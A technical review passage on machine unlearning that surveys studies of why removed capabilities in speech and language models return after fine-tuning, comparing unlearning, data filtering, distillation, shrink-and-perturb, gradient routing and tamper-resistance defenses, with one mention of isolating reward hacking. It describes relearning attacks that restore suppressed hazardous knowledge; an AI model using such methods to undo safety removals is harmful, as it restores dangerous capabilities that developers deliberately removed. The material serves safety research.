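### A forgotten language in speech models

Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Lost but not erased*, used a control that Lee and colleagues' experiment lacked. They set out to imitate people who lose their first language after being adopted abroad as children but may later relearn its sounds unusually quickly. They trained speech-recognition models with 109 million weights on one language for 8,400 updates, then switched the training entirely to another.

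In the main example, the models learned German and then French. After 4,000 updates on French, their accuracy at predicting the next piece of a German transcript had fallen to 25.9%. With scrambled input in place of the audio signals, it was 25.4%, so the models were apparently predicting from the preceding text. The researchers measured German accuracy by connecting the encoder, which processes sound and was still being trained on French, to the decoder that had produced German text before the switch. The old decoder might have failed partly because the encoder's signals had changed form, so the low score does not mean that the encoder had lost everything it had learned about German.

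After the French training was complete, Plantinga and colleagues trained the models on German again and counted the steps needed to reach 70% accuracy. They measured savings as

savings = (steps without earlier German − steps with earlier German) / steps without earlier German

The savings were 14.3% (95% confidence interval 12.3% to 16.2%) compared with models that had learned only French, and 12.8% compared with models that had learned English before French. The English-to-French models had also learned and lost a first language, so most of the advantage came from having learned German rather than from experience with several languages. The learning rate stayed constant after warm-up, so a falling learning rate could not have frozen the old knowledge in place.

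To locate the trace, the researchers trained simple classifiers to identify German speech sounds from the signals in each of the encoder's 12 layers. Earlier exposure to German helped the classifiers most in layers 1 to 4 and less in the middle layers, and made no clear difference in the last four. The experiment located the remaining information about German but did not test whether it helped the models relearn.

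Layer splicing tested that directly:

1. The researchers exchanged a block of layers between a German-to-French model and a French-only model.
2. They froze both models except for the first and last fully connected parts of the exchanged block, and trained those parts on French for 2,000 steps so that the block could work with its new neighbors.
3. They trained both models on German and compared how quickly they reached 70%.

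The gap between the models was smallest when they had exchanged the earliest layers. According to the abstract, the advantage disappeared, but the main text describes only the loss of a significant fraction of it. Either way, much of the trace was in the early layers. Plantinga and colleagues suggest that later learning reuses low-level features because so much of the network depends on them, but can overwrite higher-level features with less disruption.

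More training on the first language did not always leave a stronger trace. In three of four language pairs, the similarity between the early layers of these models and those of a model trained only on the first language peaked after about 5,000 to 6,700 updates and then declined slightly.

The 14% savings are modest and came after French training equivalent to thousands of hours of speech. Long training on other material may therefore weaken a trace without removing it. Ablating only the later layers would leave this kind of trace intact.

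### Changes along dominant directions

Two studies from 2026 propose reasons why traces in language models are easy to reactivate. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, start with how each layer represents a token, which is as a long list of numbers, or a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. The points for different tokens vary greatly along a few directions and very little along the rest. Principal component analysis finds these directions and ranks them by the variance along each, σ².

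The researchers followed signals in Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, through unlearning and relearning. For each direction k, they calculated

recovery = (u − r) / (u − o)

where o, u and r are the signal's positions along that direction before unlearning, after unlearning and after relearning. A value of 1 means that relearning fully reversed the change. Unlearning mostly changed the dominant directions, those with the highest variance, and relearning often reversed more than 90% of the change there. It reversed much less along the minor directions.

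Xiao and colleagues explain the difference with a simplified model in which the network responds linearly to small weight changes. After T relearning steps,

recovery ≈ 1 − exp(−c·σ²·T)

where c is a constant. If c·σ²·T is 3 for a dominant direction, training has reversed 95% of the change. A direction with a hundredth of the variance has recovered by only 3% at the same point. Dominant directions recover faster because many examples vary along them, so those examples' gradients add up.

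This suggests that unlearning should concentrate on minor directions. Minor Component Unlearning (MCU) removes the dominant directions from the signals before calculating the unlearning loss. An earlier method, Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR), removes them from the gradient instead. Xiao and colleagues added both to two existing methods: RMU, which pushes internal signals toward a random direction, and MLP Breaking, which makes certain layers' outputs unlike the original ones.

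Their relearning test resembles the experiments of the 1980s. They made the model unlearn a full set of questions, fine-tuned it on 80% of them and tested it on the other 20%. The table shows accuracy on questions about cyberattacks, on which the original model scored 57.6%.

| Addition | RMU, unlearned | RMU, relearned | MLP Breaking, unlearned | MLP Breaking, relearned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.7% | 54.6% | 27.3% | 55.8% |
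| MCU | 28.8% | 53.9% | 26.0% | 52.0% |
| CIR | 28.0% | 50.5% | 20.2% | 37.2% |
| CIR and MCU | 31.7% | 43.3% | 25.9% | 31.6% |

With both additions, relearning after MLP Breaking recovered only 5.7 percentage points. But MCU made little difference by itself, which is surprising if dominant directions in the signals are the main cause of fragility. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that MCU does not strictly confine the weight changes to minor directions, which may explain the small effect. CIR, which acts on the gradient, had a larger effect.

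The measurements along minor directions may also be unreliable. Unlearning barely changed the signals there, so the recovery formula divides by a number close to zero, and small fluctuations can change the result considerably.

### Shared wording

*Rethinking Benign Relearning* attributes recovery to similar wording in the new data and the forgotten material. Its main experiment used TOFU, a collection of 4,000 question-and-answer pairs about 200 invented authors. The researchers started with a Llama 2 model that had learned the whole collection, made it forget ten of the authors, and then tried to restore those authors' full names with two kinds of fine-tuning data.

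One set contained other questions about the forgotten authors, such as where they were born. The other asked for full names in the same wording as the forgotten questions, but about different authors. The researchers measured similarity by the number of single-character edits needed to turn one text into another:

similarity = 1 − edits / length of the longer text

The same-wording set scored 0.45 and the same-author set 0.23. After 50 steps of unlearning by gradient ascent, which raises the loss on the forget data, the same-author set restored none of the forgotten names, even though its questions included them. The same-wording set restored some within a few updates, although it did not contain them.

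Each answer consisted of a template, such as "The full name of the author is", followed by a name. Unlearning had suppressed the template more than the names, as measured by the increase in loss. Fine-tuning on other answers with the same template restored the template, and the forgotten names returned with it. The gradients from the same-wording set were also closer in direction to those from the forgotten questions.

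An intervention supports this explanation. The researchers paraphrased the forget questions in many ways before unlearning, which lowered their similarity to the same-wording set to 0.22. Unlearning then suppressed names and templates about equally. After 50 steps of unlearning, fine-tuning on the same-wording set no longer brought the names back.

*Rethinking Benign Relearning* also challenges the finding in *BLUR* that data on more closely related topics restore more knowledge. The *BLUR* datasets differed in size, so one pass through a larger one gave the model more updates. When the researchers allowed each dataset the same number of updates and recorded its best result, related topics lost most of their advantage. On questions about Harry Potter, meaningless Latin filler text worked about as well as text about Harry Potter.

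Shared wording does not explain the Latin result well. The Latin filler text scored 0.182 for similarity to the forgotten questions, and the Harry Potter text scored 0.189, but these low scores may reflect only the letters that any two texts share. The test also measured how closely the model's answers matched those of the original model. Unlearning can make a model produce broken text, so some of the improvement may have come from restored fluency rather than restored knowledge.

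### Where the two accounts agree

On both accounts, unlearning mainly changes what the forget data have in common with other data and leaves much of the specific content in place. Later training on data that share those features reverses the change. A template that occurs in many answers probably accounts for much of the variation in a model's internal signals, so suppressed templates may lie along dominant directions. Neither study tested this, but researchers could check whether same-wording data reverse the changes along dominant directions more than same-author data do.

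The dominant-direction account assumes that the relearning data vary along the same main directions as the forget data. It therefore does not predict which other datasets will restore a capability. The wording account makes such predictions for text, but it does not apply to Siddiqui and colleagues' image classifiers, which recovered without any text.

Both accounts also concern models that unlearned a capability through further training, a recent change that more training can reverse. After an ablation, the surviving weights keep their original values, so they contain no such change to reverse. The speed of regrowth probably depends instead on how much of the capability those weights already encoded and how easily training can connect it to the output.

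## Removal methods that leave fewer traces

Relearning should be slower when removal leaves less knowledge in the surviving weights. Developers can damage the whole network and repair only what they want to keep, or confine a capability to a few units during training and delete those units afterward. Researchers usually judge both approaches against data filtering, which keeps unwanted material out of the training data so that the model never learns it.

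### How slowly a filtered model learns

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) trained language models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens, with and without text related to biological threats. Their strong filter discards every document with at least two terms from a list of specialist words. It removed about 8% of the documents from the main stage of training and 9% from a shorter final stage. The weak filter differs only in the final stage, where a small language model checks the flagged documents and keeps those it classifies as harmless.

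O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on biology questions from WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a benchmark that tests harmless knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. The filtered models did no better than chance on a fill-in-the-blank version and showed no loss of ability in other subjects. They were then fine-tuned on papers about the filtered topic, and resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of this training, more than ten times as much as models protected by methods applied after training.

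Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text did not raise the filtered models' scores, but it quickly undid Circuit Breaking, a method that scrambles a trained model's internal signals when they relate to the unwanted topic. The knowledge that came back must already have been in the weights, as in the earlier comparisons with never-trained models.

The 10,000-step figure is hard to apply to other experiments because it depends on how much the model had to learn. If the discarded documents were of average length, the strong filter removed about 47 billion tokens, over 150 times as many as the fine-tuning supplied, though many of the removed tokens were probably harmless. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone able to run 100 steps could easily run thousands more. They think good training data would be harder to obtain, since the WMDP datasets and questions cost over $200,000 to make.

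The filtered models could still use dangerous information when a prompt supplied it, and no defense that O'Brien and colleagues tested withstood fine-tuning combined with such prompts. Filtering also seems to work less well against tendencies such as writing toxic text, which require little precise knowledge.

### Copying an unlearned model into a new network

Developers can filter data only before training. For a model that already exists, Lee and colleagues use distillation. In their experiment described earlier, a new network learned to copy the outputs of a teacher that had never been trained on Korean, and it gained no head start in learning Korean. Developers usually don't have such a teacher, so Lee and colleagues also tried teachers that had undergone ordinary unlearning.

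The experiments used RMU, described earlier, along with gradient difference and MaxEnt. Gradient difference raises the loss on forget data while lowering it on retain data. MaxEnt trains the model to give every possible next token the same probability on forget data. These methods needed labels for less than 0.01% of the original training data.

MaxEnt suppressed the bilingual model's Korean almost completely. In 100 steps, it raised the loss on Korean from 3.47 to 12.38, close to the loss of about 12.45 for a model that gives equal probability to all of the roughly 256,000 tokens in the vocabulary. The loss on English rose only from 4.94 to 4.99.

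Lee and colleagues then trained randomly initialized students to reproduce the unlearned models' predictions on English and Korean text. The students relearned both Korean and arithmetic far more slowly than their teachers, in some cases about as slowly as a never-trained baseline. The exception was that students of the RMU teacher improved less in arithmetic.

It may seem surprising that the student can read so much Korean without learning it. The reason is that distillation changes the target. For each possible next token k, the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's score for that token is

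∂L/∂zₖ = qₖ − tₖ

where zₖ is the score, qₖ is the probability the student gives the token, and tₖ is the target. In ordinary training, the target is 1 for the token that actually comes next and 0 for the others. In distillation, it is the teacher's probability.

Suppose there are four possible tokens, the student gives each a probability of 0.25, and the third one comes next in the text. In ordinary training, the gradient for the third token's score is 0.25 − 1 = −0.75, so the score rises. If the student is instead trained to match a teacher that also gives each token 0.25, all four gradients are zero and the student learns nothing about which token follows. If unlearning was incomplete and the teacher gives the third token 0.4, the gradient is 0.25 − 0.4 = −0.15, and some of the knowledge passes to the student.

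Incomplete unlearning could explain the weaker result with RMU. The RMU teacher still solved 6.8% of the multiplication and division problems, compared with 1.3% for the MaxEnt teacher, and only 62% of the addition and subtraction problems, compared with 80%. Lee and colleagues suggest that the benefit of distillation depends on how well the teacher separates the skills to be removed from those to be kept.

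### Unlearn, damage, distill

Training a student from scratch costs about as much as training the original model. To reduce the cost, Lee and colleagues start with a damaged copy of the unlearned model instead. They call the method UNDO, for Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs. It has three steps:

1. Suppress the capability with an ordinary unlearning method, and keep the result as the teacher.
2. Copy the teacher and damage all the copy's weights with shrink-and-perturb.
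3. Train the damaged copy to reproduce the teacher's outputs.

The second step uses the formula given earlier, (1 − α)θ + αβN, where α sets the degree of damage and β sets the scale of the noise. Most experiments used β = 0.1. With that value and α = 0.6, each weight keeps 40% of its value and receives noise at 6% of the scale used for a new network. The third step ends when the copy reaches 95% of the teacher's performance on the retain data, or after one pass through the original training data.

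Lee and colleagues measured how much of the gap between ordinary unlearning and data filtering the method closed:

robustness = (P_UNDO − P_unlearned) / (P_filtered − P_unlearned)

Here P is a model's performance on the removed capability in the relearning test. A score of 0 means UNDO added no resistance, and a score of 1 means the model was as resistant as one trained on filtered data.

Robustness rose with α in both experiments. For Korean, the rise was roughly linear, and α = 0.2 already made a noticeable difference. For arithmetic, α had to be at least 0.55 to help much. More damage also took longer to repair. At α = 0.6, the repair used about 35% of the original training data for Korean and 20% for arithmetic. At the strongest settings, UNDO matched the robustness of retraining from scratch on filtered data with 60–80% of the compute.

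The amount of noise mattered much less. Lee and colleagues varied β from 0.05 to 1 and found that more noise helped mainly when α was only 0.1. At higher values of α, the smaller noise levels usually worked as well as β = 1 or better, which suggests that most of the effect comes from shrinking the weights.

### Why shrink-and-perturb slows relearning here

Ash and Adams used the same operation to help networks learn. Their setting of λ = 0.6 corresponds to α = 0.4, well within the range that Lee and colleagues tested. The main difference is that Ash and Adams then trained with the correct labels for both old and new examples, which restored whatever the damage had destroyed. In UNDO, the targets come from a teacher that no longer shows the capability, so training repairs English but provides no signal for repairing Korean.

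The damaged network may well be more plastic than before, but the gain would have to be very large to make up for the lost knowledge of Korean.

Shrinking alone destroys no information. If β is 0, dividing every weight by 1 − α restores the unlearned model exactly, along with its traces. The information must be lost during the repair, when training moves the weights to new values that suit the retained skills. Someone who receives the finished model therefore cannot recover the unlearned model by reversing the shrinking.

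Lee and colleagues also used mild shrink-and-perturb to attack unlearned models. In some tests on Gemma-2-2B, a Google language model with about 2 billion weights, they applied it with α = 0.05 just before relearning. This made the defense RepNoise, which had resisted other attacks better, much easier to overcome. Such light damage probably disrupted the defense more than the underlying knowledge. The effect of shrink-and-perturb on regrowth therefore depends on its strength and on what the network learns next.

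### A weaker result on a larger model

Lee and colleagues also applied UNDO to Gemma-2-2B to remove the biology and cybersecurity knowledge that WMDP tests. They did not have the model's original training data, so they used 300 million tokens of other text for the repair, 0.015% of the 2 trillion tokens used to train the model. This was not enough to repair heavy damage. The table shows accuracy after repair on MMLU, a set of four-choice exam questions in many subjects.

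| α (with β = 0) | MMLU accuracy after repair |
|---|---|
| 0 (original model) | 55% |
| 0.25 | 49% |
| 0.35 | 37% |
| 0.6 | 25% |

Lee and colleagues used α = 0.25 for Gemma-2-2B because the model performed at chance at α = 0.6, the setting that had worked well in smaller models. The resulting models relearned the WMDP material more slowly than models treated only with MaxEnt or RMU, but they scored an average of 4.88 percentage points lower on MMLU. Other methods designed to resist relearning had a similar trade-off between resistance and general ability, so UNDO lost the clear advantage it had in the smaller experiments.

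Lee and colleagues blame the short repair and expect developers with the original data to do better. This is plausible, but a longer repair would be expensive. If Gemma-2-2B needed 35% of its training data, as the small language model did, repairing it at α = 0.6 would take 700 billion tokens. The extra cost would be smaller for developers who already plan to distill a model into a cheaper one, because they could unlearn the capability first.

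### Confining a capability to set-aside units

The other approach begins before the model has learned anything. *Memorization Sinks* (2025) points out that memorized text often draws on a model's general abilities, so removing it after training tends to damage those abilities too. Gradient routing, which Alex Cloud and colleagues proposed in 2024, controls which weights each training example can change. A developer can then direct the unwanted material into weights chosen in advance and delete those weights later.

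*Beyond Data Filtering* describes an improved version, selective gradient masking (SGTM). Before training, the researchers set aside a few units and attention heads in every block of the network. They also sort the training data into examples labelled as forget data, examples labelled as retain data, and unlabelled examples. In an experiment on removing biology, training follows these rules:

1. A labelled biology example passes through the whole network, and training computes every gradient as usual. It then sets the gradients of all the ordinary weights to zero, so the example changes only the set-aside weights.
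2. A labelled non-biology example passes through the network with the set-aside weights temporarily at zero. It changes only the ordinary weights, which learn to work without the others.
3. An unlabelled example passes through the whole network and can change any weight.

After training, the researchers set all the set-aside weights to zero.

The original version of gradient routing blocked gradients at the outputs of the ordinary units instead of at their weights. In the formulas for a single unit, the gradient for an outgoing weight is g·h, which does not depend on the gradient at the unit's own output, so biology examples could still change the outgoing weights of ordinary units. Blocking gradients at the outputs also disturbs learning in earlier layers. In the biology experiment, the original version's losses at the end of training were about the same as those of a model trained on filtered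 data after 20% of its training.

### Unlabelled forget data

SGTM's main advantage over filtering is that it tolerates missing labels. If a filter misses a document, the whole network trains on it. With SGTM, unlabelled biology text can change any weight, but in practice it mostly changes the set-aside ones, an effect Cloud and colleagues call absorption.

The same formula, g·h, may explain this. Once labelled examples have trained the set-aside units to respond to biology, unlabelled biology text also produces large outputs h in those units, and therefore large gradients. The units then reduce the error g on such text, which leaves less error for the ordinary weights to correct.

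The researchers measured leakage in a model with 64 million weights, trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the forget data. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After the removal, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on all the English and 965,000 tokens of Spanish, so in effect less than 1% of the unlabelled Spanish had leaked into the ordinary weights. Leakage was higher in smaller models, which went down to 8 million weights.

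### The Wikipedia biology test

For a more realistic test, the researchers trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia. They set aside 64 of the 4,096 units and one of the 32 attention heads in each block. They labeled the articles with Wikipedia's own topic classifier. These labels were imperfect because an article on medicine, for example, can contain a lot of biology. A weak filter removed only the biology articles, while a strict filter also removed those on medicine, chemistry and the environment.

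They then fine-tuned each model on equal amounts of biology and other text until its loss on biology matched that of a baseline model trained on everything. They also tested the baseline model after unlearning with RMU.

| Method | Steps to regain the baseline loss | Biology tokens used |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |
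| SGTM | 350 | 92 million |

Biology made up 3.7% of the 3.7 billion training tokens, or about 137 million. The strictly filtered model and the SGTM model therefore each needed about two-thirds as much biology text as the baseline model had seen in its whole training. The RMU model needed less than a tenth of what the baseline had seen. The 25-step difference between the two filters is small, but it is in the direction expected if the weak filter had let some biology through.

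The SGTM model was slightly worse than the filtered models at predicting text on general subjects, so it might have relearned slowly because it was a worse model overall. To check this, the researchers ran the same fine-tuning on earlier checkpoints of the filtered models, whose loss on general text was about the same as SGTM's or slightly higher. SGTM took about as many steps to relearn as the weakly filtered model, and it was more resistant than the strictly filtered one for only about the first 100 steps. Being a worse model overall therefore does not explain most of SGTM's resistance, but it may explain why SGTM appeared to match strict filtering.

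SGTM may have left a trace, because in the same comparison its loss on biology at first fell faster than that of the weakly filtered model, before the two curves met. The researchers suggest that SGTM had removed some of the biology only superficially. Part of the early drop may instead have been recalibration, since zeroing the set-aside weights can leave biological terms with extremely low probabilities. The researchers corrected for this in their other measurements by adjusting the output scores.

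A more serious limitation is that the SGTM model never became good at biology. Even before the removal, its loss on biology only matched what the baseline model could have reached with 15% of its training compute. After the removal, the figure was 1%. The method worked largely by preventing the ordinary weights from learning biology, and 64 units per block could not compensate for that.

A looser version, with more set-aside units and fewer blocked gradients, raised the figure before removal to 70%. After removal it was 12%, compared with about 5% for the filters. The relearning test covers only the strict version, so it does not show how quickly a model that had been good at biology would relearn it after removal.

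SGTM also weakens the model in other subjects. On general text, the model performed as if it had been trained with about 5% less compute. On medicine, chemistry and the environment, the equivalent reduction was 38%, compared with 7% for the weak filter and 67% for the strict filter.

### What happens to SGTM's zeroed units

SGTM leaves emptied units in the network, and the fine-tuning in the biology test could change every weight. The test may therefore directly measure whether freed capacity helps a capability return, depending on which weights the researchers set to zero.

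An appendix to *Beyond Data Filtering* lists the parameters removed from each set-aside unit: its incoming weights, its bias and its outgoing weights. As shown earlier, such a unit has no gradient with ReLU, GELU or most other common activation functions, so fine-tuning should never have changed it.

The set-aside attention head is in the same position. A head forms a weighted average of signals from different positions in the text and passes it on through output weights:

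output = W_O · Σ aⱼ · (W_V · xⱼ)

Here xⱼ is the signal at position j, W_V and W_O are weight matrices, and aⱼ is that position's attention weight, which depends on two more matrices, W_Q and W_K. SGTM sets all four matrices to zero for this head. The sum is then zero because W_V is zero, so W_O has no gradient. W_V, W_Q and W_K have none either, because their gradients pass through W_O, which is also zero.

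So the model almost certainly relearned biology through the ordinary weights alone, and the 350 steps measure how fast those weights learn it. The test provides no evidence about freed capacity, because the emptied units could not take part. This conclusion would change if the head had a bias for its values that the list omits, or if the fine-tuning carried over optimizer history from the original training. The researchers could easily check by looking for nonzero entries among the set-aside weights after fine-tuning.

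Which weights are zeroed also matters for safety. Zeroing only the outgoing weights of the set-aside units would have produced the same outputs after the removal, so both versions would have had the same benchmark scores. But fine-tuning could then have reconnected the units, as explained earlier.

Giving the emptied units new random incoming weights would restore their gradients and make them usable again. This would recover 64 units per block, 1.6% of the total, so any benefit from the extra capacity itself would probably be small.

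### How much the shared weights may learn

Later work applies gradient routing to larger models. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, use it to collect reward hacking (exploiting flaws in the reward) in removable units. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, add a small module for each sensitive subject to every block of models with up to 5 billion weights. Their method, GRAM, lets a developer switch off any combination of modules after training. A module that is switched off takes no part in the computation, so fine-tuning cannot rebuild the capability there.

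Roland and colleagues report results as a compute ratio, the share of its training that an ordinary model needed to reach the same loss as the model being tested. In one experiment, they trained small models on children's stories and removed four of the 48 topics. They then fine-tuned the models for 75 steps on 128 short passages from each removed topic. The ratios are all high because stories on different topics share most of their language.

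| Method | Compute ratio after removal | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Data filtering | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| MaxEnt | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM was about as resistant as filtering, while the model unlearned with MaxEnt recovered almost completely. Roland and colleagues found the same pattern in a model with 800 million weights that had separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. However, the fine-tuning used only about 500,000 tokens per subject, compared with 92 million in the SGTM test and 300 million in *Deep Ignorance*. Roland and colleagues expect that fine-tuning on much more data would partly restore the capability even in filtered models.

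When half the training data had no labels, GRAM removed the four subjects much better than filtering did. The compute ratio was 0.60 for GRAM and 0.85 for filtering. The filtered model had trained on the unlabelled forget data as if it were ordinary text. Both ratios are from before any fine-tuning, so they do not show whether GRAM's advantage would last.

GRAM also has a setting that controls how often forget data may change the shared weights as well as the module. Allowing this more often makes the model better at everything, including the removed topics. The table shows the setting's effect in the experiment with children's stories.

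| Share of forget batches that also train the shared weights | Compute ratio after removal | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| 30% | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| 100% | 0.89 | 0.97 |

In every case the developer deletes the whole module, so the differences must come from what the shared weights learned. When those weights were trained on all the forget data, the removed topics recovered almost as fully as after MaxEnt. But keeping all forget data out of the shared weights lowered the compute ratio on the other 44 topics from 0.97 to 0.90.

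## When slow relearning only shows that a model has stopped learning

A model that learns everything slowly will also relearn a removed capability slowly, even if its weights still hold that capability. Developers usually treat slow relearning as evidence that a removal worked, but it can also result from a general loss of plasticity.

Suppose an unlearned model needs 50 training steps to regain Korean and 200 steps to learn Thai, which it has never seen. A developer adds a defense, and Korean now takes 200 steps. If Thai still takes 200, the defense has removed the model's head start in Korean. If Thai now takes 800, the defense has made all learning four times slower, and the model still regains Korean in a quarter of the time Thai takes.

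Comparison with a baseline model that was never trained on the removed knowledge reveals some of these cases. Removing knowledge can at most make a model as slow as the baseline, so a model that relearns more slowly must have some other difficulty in learning. A match with the baseline is harder to interpret, because the effects of leftover knowledge and a general slowdown can cancel out. Siddiqui and colleagues' most resistant classifiers were also their least accurate, so part of their resistance may have come from general damage.

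*Activation Function Design Sustains Plasticity in Continual Learning* (2025) separates trainability, a network's ability to lower its loss on the data it is training on, from its performance on unseen examples. Trainability can fall without any loss of knowledge. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) caused this deliberately with SpecDef, a method that enlarges parts of some weight matrices and inserts extra layers to cancel the change. The model's outputs stay the same, but its loss has much higher curvature in some directions.

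Steep curvature limits the learning rate. On a bowl-shaped loss, gradient descent is stable only if

η < 2 / σ_max

where σ_max is the curvature in the steepest direction. If σ_max rises a hundredfold, the largest safe learning rate falls a hundredfold, and progress in every other direction slows with it. SpecDef slows training on all data, so a model treated with it would relearn slowly even if it had forgotten nothing.

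### Collapsed models

In the most extreme case, unlearning damages a model so badly that it can hardly do anything. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, Ataee and Triantafillou (2026) applied 12 unlearning methods to Llama-3.1-8B, using WMDP's biology and cybersecurity material as forget data. They then fine-tuned 11 of the resulting models on 50 documents from that material.

The RMU model regained 27.4 percentage points of accuracy on the forgotten subjects, and a variant called Adaptive-RMU regained 30.2. Three other models regained between 0 and 1.2 points. Those three are not among the most robust, although their recovery alone would suggest they are. The table shows why, using scores on the biology questions and on exam questions in other subjects. Guessing would score 25%.

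| Method | Biology after unlearning | Biology after relearning | Other subjects after unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 69.8% | – | 65.7% |
| ATU | 69.8% | 70.5% | 65.7% |
| DPO | 64.1% | 69.8% | 64.1% |
| RMU | 32.9% | 69.4% | 64.7% |
| Adaptive-RMU | 26.9% | 68.7% | 61.4% |
| Gradient ascent | 24.7% | 24.7% | 26.8% |
| LoKU+FILA | 23.4% | 24.8% | 25.3% |

The last two models had collapsed, and scored about as well as guessing on every subject. ATU regained little for the opposite reason, since it had removed almost nothing. DPO regained about six points because it had lost about six. It is therefore more informative to report recovery as a share of what unlearning removed:

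share regained = (after relearning − after unlearning) / (original − after unlearning)

By this measure, the RMU model regained 99% of its lost biology score and the Adaptive-RMU model regained 97%. None of the 11 models forgot the material while also keeping its general ability and resisting relearning.

TRIAGE, the framework that Ataee and Triantafillou propose, looks for collapse inside the model. For each weight, it averages the squared gradient of the loss over a set of texts:

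Fᵢ = average of (∂L/∂θᵢ)²

TRIAGE measures how sensitive the loss is to each weight before and after unlearning, using three kinds of text: forget data, related material that the model should keep, and general text from Wikipedia. RMU changed this sensitivity by 7.05% on the forget data and 0.24% on general text. Gradient ascent changed it by 4.17% on the forget data and 15.26% on general text. TRIAGE classes a method as globally destructive if the change on general text is above 1% and is at least three-quarters of the larger of the changes on the forget data and the related material.

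In this experiment, the exam scores would have identified the same collapsed models with less work. Collapse also does not prove that knowledge is gone. Gradient ascent left another model, Zephyr-7B, near chance on subjects it was not meant to forget, and TRIAGE classed the change as globally destructive, but the same fine-tuning restored 16.5 points on the forgotten subjects.

*TamperBench* (2026) addresses inconsistent testing in this field by scoring useful abilities alongside safety across 21 open-weight models and nine attacks. The ability scores can show that a model has collapsed. To detect a model that still works but learns slowly, researchers have to train it on something new.

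### Defenses that penalize ordinary learning

Li and colleagues trace one cause of poor learning to how developers train models to resist relearning. Some defenses simulate the attack by fine-tuning a copy of the model on forget data, recording the weight change Δ, and adding Δ to the defended model. They then adjust the defended model so that it still fails on the forget data with Δ added. A second loss, the retention loss, keeps the defended model's predictions on retain data close to those of a reference model.

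The reference is usually the model before the rehearsed update. Li and colleagues argue that this penalizes ordinary learning, because any update changes some predictions on retain data. They propose applying the same update Δ to the reference, so that only changes caused by the defense count as errors.

As in distillation, the gradient for each possible next word's score is the model's probability for that word minus the reference's. Suppose the update raises a word's probability from 0.2 to 0.5. When defense training begins, the defended model also gives that word a probability of 0.5 after the update. With the old reference, the gradient is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, so training pushes the probability back down. With the updated reference, the gradient is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, so training does not reverse the increase.

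More generally, if q₀ and q_Δ are the reference's probabilities before and after the update, the two gradients differ by

(p − q₀) − (p − q_Δ) = q_Δ − q₀

The model's own probability cancels, leaving only the change that the update made. Li and colleagues extend this result to the weights by multiplying it by each weight's effect on the scores. If the update does not change predictions on retain data, the two references give the same gradient.

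Undoing the update could still be harmless if it did not interfere with new tasks. To check, the researchers compared the directions of the retention gradient and a new task's gradient over 100 steps of defense training. With the old reference, they pointed partly in opposite directions throughout, so a small step to lower the retention loss raised the new task's loss. Giving the retention loss less weight shortens this step but does not reverse its direction. With the updated reference, the conflict almost disappeared.

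Update-Matched Unlearning (UMU) starts from a model that has already undergone ordinary unlearning. Each rehearsal lasts 20 training steps, and UMU applies the weight changes recorded after 5, 10 and 20 steps to both the defended model and the reference. At the end, it chooses among the last five saved versions by briefly training each to classify news articles.

### Low relearning with worse learning

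The clearest evidence for the confound comes from an experiment in which Li and colleagues removed parts of their method. The table shows the results for Llama-3.2-3B on TOFU, the collection of questions about invented authors. The researchers retrained each model on a tenth of the forget data and tested it on the rest. The scores for forgotten answers measure how much of the correct wording the model reproduced. The last column shows accuracy after fine-tuning on news classification.

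| Version | Forgotten answers at release | Forgotten answers after retraining | News accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference only | 19.3 | 45.4 | 82.0% |
| Old reference | 18.9 | 25.6 | 76.2% |
| Old reference, with selection | 18.6 | 23.9 | 78.9% |
| Updated reference | 18.3 | 24.5 | 82.4% |
| Updated reference, with selection (full UMU) | 18.5 | 25.0 | 85.2% |

Both versions with the old reference learned to classify news less well than the undefended model in all four combinations of two models and two benchmarks. They fell short by 4.3 to 5.9 points without selection and 2.0 to 3.1 points with it. Judged by relearning alone, the version with selection would still be the best choice.

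These losses are too small to explain most of the resistance. The undefended model regained about 26 points on the forgotten answers, while the defended version with the old reference and selection regained about 5, or 80% less. Both started near 61% on news classification, where the defended version improved by about 17 points instead of 21, a reduction of less than a fifth. Even this version therefore impaired relearning far more than ordinary learning. However, final accuracy can hide differences in learning speed, which matters more when the attacker has only a few examples.

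With the updated reference alone, news accuracy was only 0.4 to 1.6 points higher than the undefended model's. Most of UMU's further gain came from selection, which used the same kind of news task as the final test, but with different articles. Full UMU also improved results on sentiment, paraphrase and mathematics tasks that were not used for selection.

Li and colleagues also varied the weight of the retention loss. With the old reference, raising the weight from 0.1 to 3 lowered the score after retraining from 44.1 to 9.7, but news accuracy fell from 81.4% to 74.4%. With the updated reference, the same increase lowered the score from 42.9 to 11.3, while news accuracy rose from 82.6% to 84.6%. The scores of 9.7 and 11.3 are suspiciously low, because both models scored about 18 before retraining and answers to unrelated questions average 19.7. Retraining may have damaged these models so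 that they produce broken text, in which case their low scores are not evidence of resistance to relearning.

Training on news also brought back a little of the forgotten material. The score for forgotten answers rose by 2.9 points in the undefended model, 0.9 with full UMU and 0.3 with the old reference and selection. The model with the smallest increase also learned the least about news.

Across four unlearning methods, both benchmarks and both models, UMU lowered the scores models reached after retraining on a tenth of the forget data by 3 to 44 points. The reductions were smallest for NPO, which penalizes the model for producing the forgotten answers. Models unlearned with NPO had recovered little even without UMU. The paper's abstract gives an average reduction of 30.4 points, but that figure leaves out NPO and combines two amounts of retraining data. UMU did not make every model robust.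 With RMU on TOFU, Llama's score still rose from 13.7 to 52.3 after retraining, though it reached 88.0 without UMU.

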